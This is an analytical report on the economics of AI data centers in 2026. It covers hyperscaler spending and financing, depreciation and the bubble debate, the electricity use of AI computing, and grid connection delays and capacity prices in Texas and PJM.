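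The hyperscalers also face more competition for the racks. TrendForce expects the five largest North American cloud companies to buy 60 percent of them in 2026, down from about 70 percent in 2025.

### Hyperion

The cost of Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has risen about fivefold since Meta announced it. The budget was more than $10 billion in late 2024 and $27 billion in 2025. In July 2026 Meta raised it to more than $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*). Meta says the campus will provide more than five gigawatts at full capacity. The local utility, Entergy, plans ten new power plants to supply it, as well as 1.5 gigawatts of solar power and storage.

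The five gigawatts are still only planned. Epoch AI used construction progress and permits to forecast that the first phase would start operating in January 2028, but it could not give a completion date for the whole campus.

Meta's $50 billion does not include the chips. Deutscher cites a Bloomberg report that processors and related items bring the total to $250 billion. That is about $50 billion per gigawatt, near the top of the range of estimates. Four fifths of the total would go to equipment inside the buildings.

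Under a 2025 agreement, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital takes 80 percent of the project in return for helping to finance it, and Meta keeps 20 percent, although Blue Owl's part in the July expansion is unclear. Fitzgerald adds that Meta has a similar 20 percent share in a project in Texas. Meta has committed to invest $8.2 billion in advance, which is 20 percent of the $41 billion that the buildings for both projects are expected to cost. It has also committed to rent the finished buildings, from 2028 in Texas and from 2029 in Louisiana, and will pay for the rest that way. Unless Meta also finds partners for the chips, it will have to buy roughly $200 billion of them for Hyperion.

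### What the four largest companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The table combines his figures with Microsoft's quarterly total from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
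|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so they would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter to meet their forecasts. The Next Web (2026), using figures from Reuters, reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. For 2027, Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely unless the industry seriously slows down.

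Published totals for the same year can differ by more than $100 billion and all be correct. FactSet gives both "more than $690 billion" and "close to $800 billion", and both totals include Oracle, which Fitzgerald leaves out. The lower total counts only cash payments and uses each company's own financial year. Oracle's year ends in May and Microsoft's in June, so this total leaves out what they spent in the second half of 2026, when spending was highest. The higher total covers the calendar year and adds customer prepayments and finance leases.

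A finance lease is a long-term rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. It commits a company to years of payments but takes little cash at signing, as Epoch AI explains, so it should be counted as new capacity but not as cash spent. Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers only cash, whereas Microsoft's forecast includes finance leases, so the table's combined total is useful but not precise.

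### Paying from cash flow

Until recently these companies paid for nearly everything from operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the accounts of the same four companies and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. It found that operating cash flow was growing by 23 percent a year and capital expenditure by 70 percent. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving no free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure).

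The forecast was close. In that quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of those three companies and Microsoft at $62 billion over the preceding twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Microsoft kept the total positive, partly because it makes heavier use of finance leases, which delay cash payments.

Alphabet earned $26.5 billion in one quarter but spent more cash than its operations brought in. Operations generated $42.3 billion and capital expenditure took $51.4 billion, leaving free cash flow of negative $9.1 billion, according to company results cited by Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, gives the same free cash flow figure.

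Some of that shortfall was temporary. Alphabet paid a European antitrust fine of $5.2 billion and added $3.2 billion to its inventory, which its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, linked to TPU sales. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been only slightly negative. But the pressure on cash will continue, because Alphabet's forecast implies capital expenditure of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than the cash its operations generated in the third.

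On the October earnings call, Ashkenazi put Alphabet's future purchase commitments at $924 billion, which matches the quarterly filing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The commitments cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and some run past 2031. The filing also lists $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not started. Ashkenazi's figure of $152 billion is higher because it includes other obligations.

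Alphabet will pay for its purchase commitments as suppliers deliver, and the commitments are not debt. But they equal more than four years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. If demand for AI fell in 2028, Alphabet would still have to pay for capacity it ordered in 2026, unless its contracts let it cancel.

### Borrowing, selling shares and renting

Bonds have filled much of the gap. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures cited in scenarica's *The Crossover*. FactSet finds that new debt equaled 9 percent of the five companies' capital expenditure in their 2024 financial years and 32 percent in the twelve months to mid-2026.

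Most of the companies building this capacity can afford it. Each of them except Oracle has total debt of no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle has borrowed more heavily to build capacity for OpenAI, and in July 2026 S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above speculative grade.

After years of buying back their own shares, some large technology companies now sell new ones. In June 2026 Alphabet announced an equity raise of $84.75 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Nearly half of the total was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, which leaves Alphabet more cash to invest. In the third quarter Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from shares and $28.7 billion from bonds, and bought back no shares. Selling shares creates no debt, but it reduces existing shareholders' percentage of the company.

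A company can also rent a data center. Typically, a developer borrows from private lenders to build it, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease. FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that do not yet appear as liabilities on the five companies' balance sheets. Oracle again stands out, with leases that run for 15 to 19 years and add up to almost three times its planned capital expenditure for the 2027 financial year. It would have to replace the chips in those buildings two or three times over the term of the leases.

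In joint ventures such as Hyperion, the hyperscaler also owns part of the building it rents. Hyperscalers can support projects less visibly, through guarantees. Rijo reports that Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. These make lenders more willing to finance the projects, and cost Alphabet little unless a tenant stops paying, in which case Alphabet may have to pay instead.

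### When suppliers invest in their customers

Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, which has committed to using 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips and has made similar pledges to Google and Microsoft, according to S&P Global. Such deals can give the developer capacity it could not pay for from revenue, and give the supplier a large customer for its chips and a share of the profits if the developer succeeds.

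Demand is harder to judge when suppliers invest in their own customers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's services. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, although no new money has come in from outside. The developer does use the computers, but its purchases depend on the cloud company continuing to invest until revenue from the developer's own customers can replace that money.

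Google has one such arrangement. Its backlog, the revenue it expects from contracts already signed, totals $567.7 billion. About 3 percent of this, $16.8 billion, is from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. Anthropic's share of the backlog matters more to the argument, but it cannot be inferred from the Crux AI contracts.

### How long the machines last

Capital expenditure reduces profit gradually, because accountants divide the price of a machine by the number of years they expect it to last and deduct that amount, called depreciation, from each year's profit. Ashkenazi said that about 65 percent of Alphabet's technical spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking, which generally last six years, and 35 percent to data centers, whose parts last seven to 40 years.

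If $100 billion is divided this way, spreading the $65 billion for servers over six years comes to about $10.8 billion a year, and spreading the $35 billion for buildings over 20 years comes to $1.75 billion. The total is about $12.6 billion a year before power and staff. For the first six years, a company has to earn at least that much from the capacity, after its other costs, to avoid a loss on it.

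Depreciation charges accumulate if the spending continues. A company that invests $100 billion every year has six sets of servers on its books by the sixth year, and its annual depreciation reaches about $75 billion. At Alphabet's current pace of $200 billion a year, the annual charge would reach about $150 billion. Alphabet's charge in the third quarter of 2026 was $8.4 billion, or $33.5 billion at an annual rate. Its 2026 profits therefore reflect only a small part of what its current rate of investment will eventually cost.

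Investors such as Michael Burry also dispute the six-year life, arguing that AI chips lose their value in three or four years. With a three-year life, the annual charge on the same $100 billion rises from $12.6 billion to $23.4 billion. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, a three-year life for the IT equipment raises the yearly cost from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion, while a seven-year life lowers it to $7 billion.

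For now, market prices support the longer estimate of six years. FactSet finds that rental rates and second-hand prices are holding up well for Nvidia's A100 and H100, which are three to six years old, but it attributes part of this to the current shortage of computing. If supply caught up with demand, the older chips would probably lose value first, so today's prices are weak evidence that chips would stay valuable for six years without a shortage.

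### Is it a bubble?

Those who see a bubble point out that spending is growing much faster than sales. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) calculates that revenue at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 16.5 percent in 2025, while capital expenditure grew by 60 percent. Based on the companies' plans as of spring, revenue would grow by 15.5 percent and capital expenditure by 80 percent in 2026. A company cannot let capital expenditure outpace revenue this much for long without outside funding.

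The comparison is a little unfair, because most of that revenue comes from advertising, shopping and older software. Cloud services are closer to what the new capacity is for. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue at $30.7 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and its operating income at $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48 percent, and the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

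Based on the depreciation example, the $160 billion or so that Alphabet invested in the four quarters to September adds around $20 billion a year in depreciation. Google Cloud could absorb that, since its operating income is running at more than $44 billion a year after deducting some of that depreciation. But six years of investment at this rate would raise Alphabet's annual depreciation from $33.5 billion to about $120 billion. Its annual earnings before depreciation would then have to be nearly $90 billion higher than they are today just to keep profits level. The spending is therefore justified only if rapid growth lasts well beyond two or three years.

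Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, about what the four hyperscalers' 2026 spending will add to yearly depreciation. That is strong evidence that people will pay for AI. The two developers pay much of this revenue to the cloud companies for computing, so adding it to the cloud companies' sales would count that money twice. FactSet names dependence on these two customers as a weakness across the cloud companies.

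Returns outside the cloud are harder to find. S&P Global wrote in March that analysts could not yet connect AI investment with appreciable returns. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says customers who use its shopping assistant, Rufus, are 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase, though those customers may already have been more likely to buy. Meta was reported in July to be planning to sell spare computing capacity to other companies, which suggests that its own products were not using all of it, but also that Meta expected to find buyers.

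Investors have become less patient. After the October results, Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, falling almost 13 percent, even though Google Cloud had doubled its revenue. Amazon's fell about 7 percent, while Microsoft's rose. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5 percent, and Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported worries about financing and about returns on AI spending. According to 24/7 Wall St., the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in the two months to the end of November. Technology shares fell again on December 4.

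Share prices can fall even when all of a company's machines are in use, because investors may have overpaid for the shares. Lower share prices still make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, at a time when cash flow no longer covers the spending. Demand in 2026 looks real, and the greater danger is that companies have committed to costs that assume much higher demand in 2029 or 2030. Alphabet and Microsoft could cover a large loss with profits from their other businesses. Oracle, the private lenders behind leased data centers, and developers that need new investment to pay their computing bills would be in trouble much sooner.

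## How much electricity AI computing uses and may need

A one-gigawatt AI site draws as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. Electricity still accounts for only about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a large site. Companies publish little about how much electricity their AI machines use, so researchers usually estimate it from the number of chips and the power each one needs.

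### From chips to terawatt-hours

The estimate takes two steps:

Site power = number of accelerators × power per accelerator, including its share of the server × overheads

Yearly energy = average site power × 8,760 hours

Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies server power by two factors to estimate a site's total power. The first, 1.14, covers network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers, and gives the site's IT power. The second, the ratio of total power to IT power, is called power usage effectiveness (PUE) and covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses at full load. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most other owners.

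GPUs use less than half of an AI data center's power. Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of Nvidia's GB200 servers add 53 percent to what the GPUs draw. If other IT equipment adds 14 percent to the servers' power, and cooling and losses add 40 percent to the IT total (a PUE of 1.4), each watt of GPU power requires 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts at the site. The GPUs then use about 41 percent of the total, the rest of the servers 22 percent, other IT equipment 9 percent, and cooling and losses nearly 29 percent.

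In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the IT power of Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, at 824 megawatts (MW). Among known AI sites, only Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic in Indiana (1,037 MW) and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (946 MW) had more. Epoch AI puts Abilene's compute at 1.02 million "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match it. The site needs fewer of the newer Blackwell chips. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts (kW), or 1.81 kW per chip, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). If all of Abilene's machines are Blackwell racks, about 455,000 chips would account for its IT power.

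| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | 400,000 chips × 1.81 kW | 724 MW |
| IT power | 724 MW × 1.14 | 825 MW |
| Site power at full load | 825 MW × 1.4 | 1,155 MW |
| Average power | 1,155 MW × 70% | 809 MW |
| Energy per year | 809 MW × 8,760 hours | 7.1 TWh |

The chip count was calculated from the 824 MW, so the table illustrates the formula but does not test it. Epoch AI separately puts each Abilene building at 147 MW, after comparing six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW, so the total corresponds to about eight buildings. It expects four out of five of its IT power estimates for AI sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

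The 70 percent figure is the midpoint of the 60 to 80 percent of capacity that Epoch AI considers typical. Across that range, Abilene would use 6 to 8 TWh a year.

### Training, experiments and running models

A site's electricity use depends on what its servers are doing. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that servers used for training work at 80 percent of their maximum over the year. For servers that run models for users, they assume 20 percent by 2030. Companies install enough of these servers for the busiest hours, so many are idle at other times. An idle AI server still draws about 20 percent of its rated power.

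If a busy server draws its full rated power, a training server averages 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 84 percent of that power, and a server that answers users averages 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 percent. At these rates, the whole Abilene site would use 8.5 TWh a year if it only trained models and 3.6 TWh if it only served users.

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory researchers had few measurements, so they relied largely on industry experts for the utilization figures. Some experts told them that idle servers might draw as much as half their rated power, because operators keep machines partly active to answer faster. If the Berkeley assumptions are right, Epoch AI's 60 to 80 percent is too high for sites that mostly serve users.

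Training probably uses less than half of AI electricity. Using information from the market research firm Omdia, Smith and colleagues assume that it accounted for about 35 percent of the power AI servers drew in 2024 and will account for about 20 percent in 2030. They do not separate out research experiments, the many smaller runs in which developers test ideas before committing to a large one. Experiments can use the same machines as training, so their share cannot be reliably estimated from these figures.

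Ordinary chatbot questions account for little of the demand. In 2025 Google put the median text prompt to Gemini at 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34. The IEA calculated that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use about 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each. That is roughly half of what Abilene alone could use. Most of the planned capacity must therefore be for other work, such as training, video generation, agents and business software. Neither Google nor OpenAI has said how it will divide its capacity among these uses.

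### Why training has favored large sites

In a large training run, thousands of chips split each batch of data and must combine their weight changes before starting the next. One slow connection can leave all the other chips waiting, so developers have put as many chips as they can close together on very fast networks.

Distance between sites can slow AI training, but developers can reduce the delay, so it does not rule out training a model at several sites. As an invented example, suppose a model has a trillion weights and each site must send two bytes per weight, or two terabytes, after every batch. A link carrying one terabit per second would need 16 seconds to send the data. If the computing itself took only 10 seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. A faster link would reduce the wait. The sites could also work separately for 100 batches before exchanging results,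 which would cut the waiting to less than 2 percent of the time. But their copies of the model would diverge in between, and combining them might make the result worse.

Training is also hard to supply with power because the chips work in step. They all compute at once and then all exchange data, so power use rises during computation and falls during the exchange. The IEA cites AI data centers whose demand swung by tens of megawatts, about half their rated capacity, in less than a second.

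The largest training runs that outsiders can estimate still use much less power than the largest sites can provide. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's model database to estimate that the largest run as of August 2026 needed just over 100 MW, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 in 2020. One building at Abilene could power a run of roughly that size. Growth may have been faster than Poleg's figures suggest, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year. Developers may also have done larger runs that they haven't disclosed.

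IFP, an American think tank, expected the largest clusters to need about 5 GW and contain close to a million accelerators by 2030. It thought they would probably span several data centers, perhaps in different regions. When it made that forecast, the largest clusters had around 100,000 accelerators, a quarter of the number estimated here for Abilene.

It is less clear whether one site could reach 5 GW by then. The record for a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The current record, at New Carlisle, is about 1.2 GW including cooling, so two more doublings would bring it to about 5 GW in mid-2028. That looks optimistic, because Epoch AI expects only the first phase of Meta's planned 5 GW campus in Louisiana to start operating that year. If power on that scale is hard to get in one place, developers have a good reason to accept the losses from training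 at several sites.

Running models is much easier to spread across sites, because a reply needs only a small part of a site's hardware and machines serving different users hardly need to communicate. A company can send a request to any of its sites with a free server, as long as the delay is acceptable.

### How much the world's data centers use

Data centers used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, for ordinary websites, company software and storage as well as AI. In April 2026 the IEA projected 950 TWh for 2030. In its November outlook, it projected roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

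Dividing these amounts by 8.76 gives average power in gigawatts. Data centers drew about 55 GW on average in 2025 and would draw about 114 GW in 2030. The increase of 59 GW is about the output of 59 large reactors running continuously.

Data centers still use a modest share of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025, which makes their share about 1.7 percent. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives an IEA forecast of 33,600 TWh for 2030. If data centers used 1,000 TWh that year, their share would be 3 percent, and they would account for a little under a tenth of the growth in world demand. Industry, cooling and electric vehicles account for much of the rest of that growth. The problem is more serious locally, since data centers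 already use 20 to 30 percent of the electricity in some of the states and cities where they cluster.

AI accounts for most of the expected increase. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centers will use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, which implies they used about 150 TWh in 2025. If their consumption kept growing by 50 percent a year, as it did in 2025, it would pass 465 TWh in 2028. The IEA expects slower growth because of shortages of memory, transformers and gas turbines, and long waits for grid connections.

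Satellite estimates suggest that this central projection is not too high. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a capacity of 19.6 GW including cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. If the remaining compute needs power in proportion, the total is about 43 GW. At 70 percent of capacity, that would use 260 TWh a year, or between 150 and 400 TWh given the uncertainty in the share. The older chips outside the sample probably need more power for the same compute, which would raise the figure. But capacity in late 2026 overstates use over the whole year, because some of it was added after January.

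### Why forecasts for the United States differ

Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. They expect 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent. Data centers would account for about a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. The table compares their forecast with two others they cite, one from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry.

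| Forecast | US data centers in 2030 | Average power | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 74 GW (59–96) | Shipments of servers and chips |
| EPRI, 2026 | About 390–800 TWh | 45–91 GW | Existing and announced projects |
| IEA, 2025 | About 430 TWh | 49 GW | Shipments of servers and chips |

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), an earlier forecast written with Epoch AI, projects the power capacity of AI data centers rather than their yearly energy use, so it is hard to place in this table.

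The Berkeley and IEA forecasts differ by more than 200 TWh, although they use much the same method. Both multiply expected server shipments by the power each server draws. But shipment forecasts change quickly. In the data that Smith and colleagues used, analysts had cut their forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half. Over part of the same period, they raised their forecasts of accelerator revenue because they expected fewer but more powerful and expensive chips.

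Smith and colleagues also had no figures for where companies install custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Their central case puts all of them in the United States, although Google also rents out TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Cutting expected installations of accelerators by 15 percent, partly to allow for chips installed abroad, lowers the central result for 2030 to 578 TWh. Shortening the working life of AI servers from five years to four, with no other change, lowers the central result to 590 TWh because fewer machines are running at any time.

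Utilization matters more than either of these. When the researchers raised both utilization and idle power from 20 to 30 percent for servers that run models, their forecast of US consumption in 2030 rose by 133 TWh to 782 TWh, with no change in the number of machines. That increase is almost as much as AI-focused data centers used worldwide in 2025.

Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* explains that EPRI's 2026 forecast starts from construction projects and assumes what share of them companies will finish and how much of the capacity they will use. This method is better than one based on shipments at showing where demand will arise, but companies can cancel or shrink projects.

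Requests for grid connections are a much less reliable basis for forecasting demand. In Texas, the queue of large customers, mostly data centers, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Developers can apply in several places for a single data center, so adding up the queues can count the same project more than once. Other applicants may lack funding or a tenant.

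The queue is unrealistic given the supply of chips. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. Applying Epoch AI's overheads, these servers would need 34 to 40 GW of site capacity. Data center requests in Texas alone total about 160 GW, which would take at least four years of global server supply to fill at that rate.

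Even a finished connection does not show how much electricity a site will use. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half of their connection capacity on average, because they keep equipment in reserve and need time for maintenance. Their forecast of 649 TWh therefore corresponds to 148 GW of connections. Assuming 80 percent utilization of the same 148 GW would give about 1,040 TWh, more than the IEA projects for the entire world.

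The Berkeley forecast is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's world total. If American data centers used 649 of the world's 1,000 TWh in 2030, data centers elsewhere would use about 350 TWh, up from roughly 250 TWh in 2025. That is growth of only 7 percent a year, despite the large projects planned in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Either the American figure is too high or the world figure is too low. The Berkeley team's earlier report gives some reason to suspect that the American figure is too high, since actual use in 2024 was at the low end of its estimated range.

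### Whether efficiency lowers the total

The electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen very fast. The performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30 to 40 percent a year over the past decade, and research cited by the IEA finds that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance has halved about every eight months. Together, these two trends would cut the electricity needed for the same result by about three-quarters each year. Companies also save energy by processing many users' requests together and sending simple questions to small models. Google reported that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025.

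Better chips can use more power. An Nvidia chip from 2020 was rated at about 400 watts, while a current Blackwell chip is rated at 1,000. The Blackwell chip does far more work, but a company that replaces its old chips one for one will still need a larger electricity supply.

Cooling offers smaller savings. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its total consumption by a quarter, but an operator can do this only once, and the newest AI sites are already close to the lower figure. Smith and colleagues expect the average for all US data centers to improve from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030, which would save about 6 percent.

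People have started giving AI tasks that use much more electricity. The IEA's estimates range from 0.05 watt-hours for a simple text reply to 50 watt-hours for an agent that reasons through several steps. These figures count only the electricity used by GPUs, and the one for agents is an order-of-magnitude estimate. At 50 watt-hours each, 10 billion agent tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year, more than a third of what all data centers used in 2025.

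The world's data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those focused on AI used 50 percent more, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Electricity use rose even though the energy needed per AI task fell at least tenfold over the same period. Taken literally, these figures mean that AI-focused data centers could have done about 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. The large model providers reported only about three times as many active users, so much of the extra capacity probably went to heavier use per person, training and experiments.

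In the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency makes something so much cheaper that people use more of the resource it needs. The rise in AI electricity use fits this description, but that does not prove that efficiency caused it. People also use agents because models have become good enough to complete long tasks, and investors have been paying for capacity well before customers need it.

Over the next few years, AI's electricity use will probably depend more on the number of chips than on the efficiency of each reply. If better software halves the computing needed for a reply, the same server can produce twice as many replies or run experiments in the time saved. Its electricity use falls only if it sits idle, and even then it draws about a fifth of its rated power. Software gains would reduce total electricity demand if they led companies to order fewer chips, but in 2026 the hyperscalers were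 still raising their spending forecasts and memory makers could not keep up with orders.

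## Connecting data centers to the grid, and who pays

An AI server earns nothing until it has power, and in much of the United States, data centers are finished before they can get it. A KPMG survey of 100 senior leaders in April 2026 found that developers were waiting several years for electricity even after finishing construction. At Epoch AI's rates, each month of waiting costs the owner of one gigawatt of installed hardware about $600 million.

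### From request to power

A developer starts by asking the local utility to connect a particular site, stating the maximum power it wants and the date. Applying takes little time or money. In Texas, a company only had to fill out an information form to get in line, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 fee and takes a study deposit of $100,000, or $300,000 if the site needs a more detailed electrical study. These amounts appear in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity. Even the larger deposit is tiny next to the cost of a one-gigawatt site, so it does little to discourage duplicate applications.

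Engineers at the utility and the regional grid operator then simulate the grid with the new customer connected to find lines and transformers that would overload at peak demand or when another line fails. They may also check how the site would behave during a disturbance, because its demand can swing abruptly. PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or parts of thirteen eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., proposed in November 2026 to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

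The result of each study depends on which other projects go ahead. If a developer withdraws, engineers may have to redo the work for the projects behind it, so speculative requests delay serious ones. The Texas queue contains a great many speculative requests. It roughly doubled between January and June 2026, to about 474 GW, according to what ERCOT (2026), the state's grid operator, told a Texas Senate hearing. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down a slightly earlier total.

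| Status of large-customer requests in Texas, April 2026 | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Main study requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to connect, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 1% |
| Drawing power | 5.9 GW | 1% |
| Total | 445.8 GW | 100% |

Texas used to study large electricity users' requests to connect to the grid one at a time. In the summer of 2026 its grid operator, ERCOT, began assessing them in groups so that it could limit their total demand in each area to what the grid can support, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). The first group, Batch Zero, is for projects that already have land and financing, and it was scheduled to run until April 2027. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to verify every data center project before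 advancing it. ERCOT then held back the notices it had been about to send, according to its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026).

If the study finds an overload, new lines or substations have to be built, which is usually the slowest step. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, puts the wait for a large power transformer at two to four years from most manufacturers. The utilities in KPMG's survey also blamed slow permits and shortages of switchgear, the equipment that isolates faulty circuits. A new transmission line needs a route and approval from the regulators along it.

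KPMG finds delays of up to four years for large projects nationally. Waits are longer in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, where a 100 MW connection takes seven years on average, according to Electrical Contractor. Dominion Energy, the main utility in the area, told investors that connection takes four to seven years from the request, according to Statementdog's *道明尼資源 (D) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of its October 2025 earnings call. The region still added more than a gigawatt in 2025, because developers had applied for that capacity years earlier.

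While the engineers work, the developer and the utility sign a series of contracts. Dominion Energy uses one for engineering, another for construction and a third for electric service. In July 2025 its contracts covered 47 GW, but 30.1 GW had reached only the engineering stage. Utility Dive reports that the two later contracts guarantee Dominion payments even if the customer withdraws. Dominion forecast only 16.6 GW of data center demand by 2046, partly because customers reserve more capacity than they use.

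Power then usually arrives in stages. Some sites accept a provisional connection, which the grid operator can interrupt when power is short. One analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected delays at 50 to 60 percent of data center projects.

New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection. At the end of 2025, more than 2,060 GW of generation and storage was waiting to connect, about twice the capacity of all existing US plants. Most of it will probably never be built. Only 13 percent of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019 had reached commercial operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in Quartz (2026).

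### How the costs reach other customers

A transmission owner recovers the cost of a new line over decades through charges on everyone who uses its network. When a utility strengthens the grid for a data center, households and other businesses in the area pay part of the cost, and customers elsewhere in the region also help pay for some lines. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in Dominion's area, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

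That comes to $1.2 billion per gigawatt, less than 3 percent of the $44 billion that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs. Developers could therefore pay for most upgrades themselves without much effect on their plans. Other customers face the greatest risk when a utility builds a line for a data center that never opens or uses half the power its developer requested, because the line still has to be paid off.

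Data centers also raise the price of capacity, and in PJM this effect has been faster and easier to measure. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and adds a reserve. It then holds an auction in which power plants offer to be available for a price, separate from any electricity they sell. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity and pays them all the same price. When demand rises and few new plants open, that price rises for every megawatt, including those serving customers whose own use has not changed.

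The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists the prices for the last five auctions.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 (at the cap) |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 (at the cap) |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 (at the cap) |

PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed on the cap. Without the cap, the 2027/2028 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more, according to a market monitor estimate reported by Utility Dive.

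In its latest auction, in July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity for one year at a total cost of $16.4 billion. PJM (2026) reports that this still left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard, which allows for one shortage in ten years. The region will have less protection against a severe cold spell or several plant failures at once, though blackouts are not certain because PJM will still have a 14.7 percent reserve. Despite high prices, new plants and upgrades to old ones accounted for only 525 MW.

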